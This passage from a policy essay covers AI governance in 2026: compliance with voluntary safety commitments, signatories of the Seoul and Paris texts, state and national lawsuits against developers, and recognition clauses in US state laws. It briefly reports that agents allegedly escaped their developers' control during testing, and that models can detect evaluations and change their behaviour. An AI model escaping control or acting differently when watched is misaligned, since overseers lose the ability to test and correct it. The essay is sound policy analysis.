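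Customers reward some promises more than others. They can easily compare models' capabilities but will rarely ask about a supplier's programme against insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, but only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

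A company may decline to join a voluntary commitment because it objects to the content, as Meta did with the EU Code, or because its lawyers fear that someone will hold it to its words. Rivals that cooperate also risk being sued. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a CBS News report on a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to be careful about joint promises of restraint.

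### Who signed in Seoul and in Paris

Only five of the sixteen original Seoul signatories also signed the Paris Call, going by the list that Government.nl published.

| | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul and Paris | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Seoul only | Amazon, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
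| Paris only | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia |
| Large developers on neither list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Stanciuc also counts Sakana AI among the Paris signatories.

Google and Meta are the most notable companies that did not sign the Paris Call. Google signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so it does not avoid voluntary texts in general. But the Code makes it easier to comply with the AI Act, a benefit the Paris Call does not offer. Meta's absence fits its earlier refusal to sign the Code. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US government did not sign either, so American companies may have felt little pressure from Washington to sign.

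Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul, but no Chinese company signed in Paris. The Paris promises on shutdown and disclosure therefore do not cover several of the developers whose models matter most.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues measured how well companies were keeping the eight White House commitments at the end of 2024, before many of today's laws and models existed. They used the wording of the commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own public documents gave enough evidence. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

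Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to determine what a company must do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only in July 2024. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

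Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its individual scores fit the lower figure. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

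The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it was inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either and met the indicators automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero, even though most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. But they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

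A score of 53% therefore means that the researchers found public proof for about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke 47% of their promises. The study also cannot show that the commitments caused anything, because it does not measure what the same companies would have done without them. MIT Technology Review had earlier surveyed the first seven signatories and received six replies, which Wang and colleagues discuss. That survey also found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information, but it relied on the companies' own brief answers.

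### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The signatories missing from its list included IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. xAI published a draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and the final version in August. Companies kept this promise better than most of the White House commitments, but METR's count shows only that the documents exist.

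Some companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause training if it could not show its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

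OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competition as their reason for weakening their commitments. The argument has some force, because the world may be no safer if one developer stops and the others continue. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what rivals do. The text does let companies change their approach if they explain why, so both companies can say that they followed its procedure.

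Disputes also arise over what a framework means. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, although the model had reached the "high" level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project argued that the release broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the dispute concerned legal compliance as well as OpenAI's reputation.

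A newer paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), is more pessimistic about voluntary commitments as a system. It compares six ways of governing AI, including the AI Act, the UK's testing institute and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but also says they are what actually governs the most capable systems. The second claim has been harder to defend since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against those same developers. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the resulting patterns as hypotheses.

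The same paper points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. No study of public documents can overcome this problem. A company could run the tests it promised and publish the results honestly, and a researcher would count the promise as kept, but the results might not describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### California's case against OpenAI

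A promise can gain legal force without a new AI law if a company uses it to describe its products or practices to the public. Most American states prohibit businesses from making misleading statements. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state can generally prove that a practice is fraudulent by showing that it was likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company intended to.

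California used this law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

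OpenAI's own assurances are therefore central to the deception claim. The complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out that claim, do not mention the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call. The state doesn't need them, since a statement on a company's website can mislead people just as a summit pledge can. OpenAI signed the Paris Call only in November, so it could not have broken that promise in July. The Seoul commitments were already in place by then, so the state could use them as further evidence of what OpenAI told the public.

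The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. This claim depends on the danger the testing poses, and it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

California's case against OpenAI partly concerns incidents the company did not disclose publicly. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, and says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

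OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This response addresses the charge of unusual carelessness better than the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its testing. No court has ruled on either charge.

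California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to every customer. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly, a court order to stop the practices. The order would bind OpenAI directly, and breaking it would be contempt of court.

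The Unfair Competition Law may also cover conduct that SB 53 does not, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly and exempts false statements made in good faith.

Florida had already taken a similar approach in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The state's Attorney General accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The suit mainly concerns harm to users, such as self-harm, but in September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after this filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause, but no voluntary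 commitment is known to have had a comparable effect.

### The nonprofits' case against five developers

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new frontier models. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that hack third parties or can escape their developers' control.

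Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' warnings about risk rather than their safety promises. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and treat them as proof that the companies know the danger and continue anyway.

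Staying out of voluntary initiatives didn't protect Google and Meta from this suit. The suit is also much more ambitious than California's, because the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is itself unlawful or unfair. Unlike the Attorney General, private parties who use this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

### Securities filings, contracts and reasonable care

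The nonprofits also quote a filing that Anthropic made with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, in which it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Companies that sell shares must disclose material risks, and investors can sue if important statements in such a filing are false or misleading. Shareholders could therefore sue a developer that falsely told investors it followed its safety framework. They would normally have to show a financial loss, so such suits protect the public only indirectly. American courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague or aspirational statements, which investors are not supposed to take literally.

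A contract is a more direct way to hold a developer to its commitments. A bank or government department that buys access to a model can require the developer to follow its published framework and give notice before weakening it. If the developer breaks that term, the customer can claim damages or end the contract, though it may choose to accept a discount instead of suing. Other people normally cannot enforce the term, and the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call are not contracts with the public. Large buyers are best placed to demand such terms, while many small ones have to accept whatever the developer offers.

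Promises can also matter in negligence cases, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. A victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent could cite the Seoul commitments as evidence of what careful developers do. This could count even against a developer that never signed, if most of its competitors had adopted the same precautions. Signing would not be a complete defence, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not providing working radios, although most tug owners did not provide them. The victim would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm, which may be difficult when the developer holds the logs.

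### Does liability make companies promise less?

Companies already have a reason to keep their SB 53 frameworks vague, and the same reason applies to any public promise that someone might cite in court. Frequent lawsuits could therefore lead companies to make vaguer, weaker commitments, which would give the public less information and which a judge may find too aspirational to enforce.

Legal risk did not stop OpenAI from signing the Paris Call. It signed five months after Florida sued it and while California was already investigating it. But much of the Paris text is vague, as one would expect if companies respond to liability by softening the wording rather than refusing to sign. The evidence from companies' frameworks is also mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their frameworks before the 2026 lawsuits, and both said they did so because of competition. But SB 53 had taken effect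 less than two months before Anthropic's change and had made its framework enforceable, so legal risk may have played a part.

A voluntary promise can have an effect even if it is unenforceable. No court could have enforced the Seoul promise, yet ten of the sixteen companies published a framework, and legislators in California and New York later had existing documents to build on. The White House study gives some support to the opposite view, that little would be lost if companies stopped making such promises, since researchers could find public proof for only about half of what companies had promised.

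The risk of discouraging promises seems acceptable where the law punishes false descriptions of what a company already does. A developer can avoid that liability by describing its testing accurately or not boasting about it, and the public loses nothing of value if inflated assurances disappear. The risk is more serious for promises about the future, because a company may make one honestly and later be unable to keep it. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating a company that openly announces a change more leniently than one that keeps advertising a safeguard it has abandoned.

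The nonprofits' case creates a different danger because it uses accurate warnings against the people who gave them. If it succeeds on that basis, executives will have a strong reason to say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and research papers. Securities law would still require publicly traded companies to disclose material risks, but it would not cover developers that stay private and raise no money from investors.

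## How governments combine law and voluntary initiatives

Governments join voluntary initiatives for different reasons. Some want other countries to adopt rules like their own, some want to act before they can pass a law, and others would rather not pass one. A government may also sign to keep a place in talks that will affect it. Few governments state these motives, so outsiders have to infer them from what each government signs and what it does at home.

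### The European Union

The EU already regulates frontier models, so it loses little by asking others to do the same. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined national leaders in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The AI Act and the EU Code already cover much of what the signatories ask of developers, including testing and outside evaluation. If other countries also required these measures, developers would have less extra work to do to sell in Europe and less reason to complain that European rules are unusually strict.

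The EU can also join a wider agreement without writing new rules for companies, as it did with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

But European leaders also worry about falling behind the United States and China in AI. At a summit in Dublin in November, they discussed how to catch up while protecting citizens, according to Euronews' *Sommet IA de Dublin* (2026). The same worry had already led the EU to soften parts of the AI Act that summer.

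### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law on frontier models. Since hosting the Bletchley summit in 2023, it has relied on its AI Security Institute, agreements with developers, and diplomacy. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

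Burnham wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

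Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

Britain has reasonable grounds to wait for an international agreement before legislating. Most frontier developers are American, and the British market is much smaller than the EU's, so a demanding British law might lead companies to delay products in Britain instead of changing them. A bill written after an agreement would also be easier to match with other countries' rules.

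But California legislated without waiting for an international agreement, and the G20 works by consensus. Eight of its 19 member countries appear on the first official list for the September Call or the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call, and only Canada is on both. The United States, China and India are on neither. Burnham therefore needs agreement from governments that have not endorsed even these non-binding texts, and could get it most easily by asking for less.

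Britain has moved faster with individual partners. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries are also exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their safety institutes. A month later Britain agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI security, defence, computing power and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements can improve testing soon, but they place no duties on developers.

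### The United States

The US federal government comes closest to using voluntary commitments instead of legislation. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The administration has obtained pledges from companies, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

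The administration has nevertheless used binding powers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. The administration therefore seems to object more to general rules that would apply to every developer than to government control of particular models.

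Developers may find model-by-model decisions by officials no less burdensome than a statute, because a published duty is easier to prepare for. A statute would also limit what the officials could do.

The US government has continued to take part in international talks without signing the resulting texts, as with the Paris Call. Its position could change when the new, Democratic-controlled Congress meets, though Trump could veto any bill it passes.

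### Japan and China

Japan gained international influence through the Hiroshima process while its AI law imposed no penalties. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call and outlined a bill with penalties. The Japanese government has apparently concluded that it needs legal powers as well as a leading role in voluntary initiatives.

China has done almost the reverse, adopting binding rules at home but making few international promises about frontier models. Al-Maamari (2025) compares AI rules in the EU, the United States, the UK and China in *Between Innovation and Oversight*. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI-generated content to follow "Core Socialist Values" and not disrupt economic or social order. Providers must monitor their services for abnormal activity or content. China often requires companies to register their algorithms and have them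 audited, though Al-Maamari notes that the country's centralised system limits public transparency and outside oversight.

These rules are binding, but they mainly cover services offered to the public and their output. They do not require a developer to publish a safety framework or set a threshold for catastrophic risk. Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety supervision.

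China signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the autumn 2026 declarations. Since July 2025 it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed to base in Shanghai. Having its own organization would give China more say over the agenda than signing a text drafted in Oslo or Paris. The organization could also appeal to countries that care more about access to AI than about the risks of frontier models.

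### The September Call and the Paris Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September Call on 21 September 2026. Støre had explained the motive a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), arguing that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

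The reported number of signatories to the September Call varies by date and source. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Two of them were Finland's president and prime minister, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

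The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, the same numbers as in early press reports. It also lists four civil society signatories: Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The list that Government.nl published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, bringing the total to nine governments. It omits civil society and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies.

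The table sorts governments by the September Call's launch list and the Dutch list for Paris. Both declarations were open to new signatories.

| | Governments and EU institutions |
|---|---|
| Both declarations | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; European Commission |
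| Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Major AI powers on neither list | China, India, United States |

No company signed the September Call, so leaders did not have to agree the wording with the developers they wanted to test. This may have made it easier to ask for mandatory testing. Leaders also asked governments to give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which may partly explain why Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined.

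The September signatories ask for strong measures but do not promise to legislate. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution.

The Paris signatories address national law more directly, agreeing on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". They also address legal accountability for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated reasons are to protect victims and to give AI companies legal certainty. None of this obliges a government to pass a law by a given date or to make companies pay for the damage they cause.

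The official copies of the Paris Call differ slightly. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) published by the Élysée, the French president's office, add "verification", meaning checks on whether others keep their promises. The addition has little practical effect because the commitments that follow do not provide for signatories to check on one another.

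No EU institution is on the Paris list, although von der Leyen had signed in September. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents at the time, so a joint declaration with them could have been awkward. Macron may also have intended the text only for national leaders and companies.

Its absence makes one commitment slightly unclear. Signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, but in the EU the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and it is not a national authority. France, Finland and the Netherlands probably meant the phrase to cover the Commission, and the AI Act binds companies in any case. The September Call avoids the problem by referring to "governments and regional organisations".

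### Does EU law spread through market size?

The EU may influence other countries without a formal agreement, through what scholars call the Brussels effect. International companies adopt EU rules to keep access to its large market, and so apply them elsewhere too. Al-Maamari notes that researchers expect the AI Act to become a global standard in practice for this reason, though questions remain about its enforcement.

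In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules strict. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and making a separate version of a product for each market must be impractical or too costly.

The EU has a large market and strict rules. A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its offices, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the Union. Whether the EU can enforce the rules is less certain, because the AI Office has few people to evaluate models.

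Whether a company can limit its compliance to Europe depends on what the law requires. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer has little reason to build a separate one for Europe. If it fixes a dangerous weakness in the model to satisfy the EU's AI Office, users in Brazil or India can benefit too. But a confidential report to the AI Office gives a regulator in Tokyo no information. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, citing regulatory uncertainty.

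EU rules can also spread if other legislatures copy them, but there is less evidence of this for frontier models. California and New York set their computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's, and New York took most of its final text from California. The EU Code has had a more visible influence on practice, for instance on METR's template for safety frameworks, but the Code itself drew on what American developers were already doing.

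The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, weakens the Brussels effect for some duties more than others. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies are therefore not yet legally required to apply those rules, in Europe or elsewhere, and foreign legislators cannot yet learn from how they work in practice.

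Frontier developers gained much less from the Omnibus, which left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on schedule, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. Not all the amendments reduced regulation, since the EU also added a ban on apps that produce fake sexual images.

American pressure could weaken the effect further. The US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Still, European concerns seem to have shaped the Omnibus more than American pressure did. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Omnibus postponed rules that apply to many European businesses but left in place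 the duties that mainly affect American frontier developers.

Enforcement will be a better test of American influence than changes to the AI Act's wording, because the Commission could avoid a dispute by keeping the wording and never fining an American developer. The lack of a fine by early December is weak evidence, since the Commission had held its powers for only four months. If it found a clear breach and took no action, companies elsewhere would have less reason to treat European rules as a worldwide minimum.

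### Do voluntary initiatives delay legislation?

Critics argue that voluntary initiatives let governments appear active while they put off legislation. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* describes an open letter calling for binding international rules. It argues that OpenAI, Meta and Google, by contrast, tend to favour non-binding commitments, which let them look responsible without giving up control to regulators. It also claims that these companies have consistently resisted outside oversight, but this is out of date for OpenAI, which has since given outside assessors access, though it decides how much they can see.

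The critics' best evidence is the United States, where Congress has still not passed a law to replace the voluntary commitments the White House secured in 2023. They can now also cite the UK, where the prime minister has put an international agreement ahead of a bill.

They can also point to the weakness of the promises. According to Stanciuc, the French safety centre CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. Scott (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they would be without the United States and China.

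Supporters reply that voluntary work prepares the way for law, as companies' safety frameworks did for the EU Code and SB 53. The Paris Call may do the same. Nine companies have now endorsed the need for a regulatory framework, so they will find it harder to oppose every law on principle. They can still oppose particular bills, and companies often use the word "predictable" when they want lighter rules.

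Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the voluntary texts, but the order of events offers some evidence. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima code. California's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, before it passed SB 53. In both places legislators already wanted a law, and voluntary practice influenced what went into it. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing in 2023, so the White House commitments may have filled a gap in legislation more than they caused it. Voluntary initiatives seem to influence what laws contain more than whether legislators want to pass them.

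Japan led a voluntary process before it began preparing penalties, and its case does not clearly support either account. Supporters of the voluntary work can argue that it gave officials experience and contacts they will need to enforce a law. Critics can answer that Japan had no power for three years over the foreign models it was worried about, and that fear of cyberattacks did more than any questionnaire to change its policy.

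The UK could offer clearer evidence in 2027. If ministers draft a bill while they negotiate the Manchester Compact, they can put the agreed principles into law soon after the G20 meets. If they wait for the G20 to finish, any member that delays the Compact will also delay British legislation.

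## Recognition, common standards and shared institutions

Governments can make their rules on frontier AI more compatible without waiting for the G20. One regime can recognise another by accepting compliance with the other's rules as meeting some or all of its own requirements. Governments can also base their rules on the same technical standards, have their authorities work together, or set up an international body. These approaches can each link laws with other laws or with voluntary initiatives, but they differ in how much work they save developers and how much control governments give up.

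### Recognition clauses in American state laws

California's SB 53 already contains a recognition clause, but it covers only incident reports and only federal rules. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not provide for any report to California.

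A developer that wants to rely on a designated document must tell the Office. It then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and it breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal ones. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

Federal guidance is usually not binding, but the clause could make it enforceable. A company that had chosen to rely on designated guidance would violate SB 53 by ignoring it.

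The federal government currently has little that California could recognise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, describes an executive order from that month that created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. The framework would not fit the clause because it provides access for testing, not incident reporting.

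New York's RAISE Act has almost the same clause but usefully adds a reporting requirement. According to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, a developer that relies on a federal regime must send New York copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed the report on.

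In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois must designate qualifying federal rules, whereas California and New York may choose not to. But fewer rules will qualify in Illinois, because a federal regime must match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits as well as incidents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

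A single federal reporting rule might satisfy some states and not others. A ten-day deadline would be shorter than California's 15 days but much longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Without an audit requirement, the federal rule would not qualify in Illinois whatever its deadline.

### An example of partial recognition

Suppose the federal government required incident reports within 48 hours and New York designated that rule. Larkfield, the invented developer, now has $2 billion in revenue and a model above the American computing threshold. It tells New York that it will rely on the federal rule.

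After an incident, Larkfield reports to the federal agency in hour 40 and sends New York a copy. New York accepts the report without asking for another in its own format. It still requires everything the federal rule leaves out, including Larkfield's published safety framework, its transparency reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

If Larkfield had reported in hour 60, it would have broken New York law, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. Larkfield had chosen the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the RAISE Act. Recognition therefore saves a developer work but does not let it switch to the easier rule after the event.

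Sending the copy is little extra work for Larkfield, and it lets New York officials see what happened, check whether the federal rule is working and decide whether to keep recognising it. A regulator that accepts another regime without seeing any reports has to trust that the regime is working.

### Proposals to accept the EU Code or federal testing

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI asked for much broader recognition, under which signing a framework like the EU Code or a federal safety agreement would count as compliance with state law. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies, unlike a state, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise.

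The argument about expertise is a good one, since California has no equivalent of the federal testing centre. But as worded, the letter's proposal would let a developer qualify just by signing. It could sign the EU Code, neglect its commitments and still count as compliant in California. SB 53's own clause instead requires a developer to meet the standard it relies on.

Federal testing agreements are an even weaker substitute. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds objects that these agreements are often "bespoke, voluntary arrangements" for particular tests and differ fundamentally from binding state duties. An agency might test a model's hacking skills thoroughly and never look at how the company handles incidents or treats employees who raise concerns.

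The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, would have attached a larger reward to recognition. According to its synopsis, a frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Under the bill's text, a developer with a substantially similar protocol could meet these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A commitment to follow EU requirements could therefore have protected a negligent developer from lawsuits by victims in Illinois. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July.

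| | Accepted regime | State duty it would satisfy | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Designated federal rules or guidance | Incident reporting | Declare its choice and meet the federal standard |
| New York RAISE Act | Designated federal rules or guidance | Incident reporting | Declare its choice, meet the federal standard and send copies of reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Designated federal rules or guidance that also cover risk mitigation and audits | The corresponding duties | Declare its choice and meet the federal standard |
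| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | EU safety requirements under Article 56, or a federal agreement | Conditions for protection from liability | Agree to be bound or make the agreement, and have a similar safety protocol |
| OpenAI's 2025 proposal | EU Code or a similar framework, or a federal safety agreement | State requirements for frontier developers | Sign |

It would be safer for California to accept the EU Code only in part. California could take the risk assessment that Larkfield had prepared for the AI Office and ask only for what the Code leaves out. Larkfield would still have to publish a full framework, because the Code provides for only a summary, and set up the anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns that Cooley lists among SB 53's requirements. California would also have to keep its power to sue over false statements.

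Recognition in the other direction, with the AI Office accepting Californian documents in place of its own, would leave out much more. CSIS finds that no American state law covers as many models, kinds of risk or types of harm as the EU's rules do. It cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, of three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The AI Office would have no Californian documents for most of those models, and for the rest it would still have to ask about risks such as large-scale manipulation.

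OpenAI has since changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wants states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, and now includes independent audits among the core elements. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said in August 2026 that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

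Matching laws save much of the work that recognition would, and each state can still enforce its own law. But the laws can become less alike over time. Cooley thinks a developer could use one compliance approach for California and New York, but warns that New York's new office may add further differences through its regulations.

### Technical standards with legal effect

A technical standard can describe how to test a model or protect its weights in enough detail for every regulator to use. Two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have a joint committee on AI. Their standards are voluntary, but one can gain legal effect in the EU in four steps:

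1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers particular legal duties.
2. A European committee writes its own text or starts from an international standard and adapts it to the law.
3. Europe's national standards bodies vote on the text.
4. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step it is a harmonised standard, which gives the presumption of conformity that the EU Code cannot.

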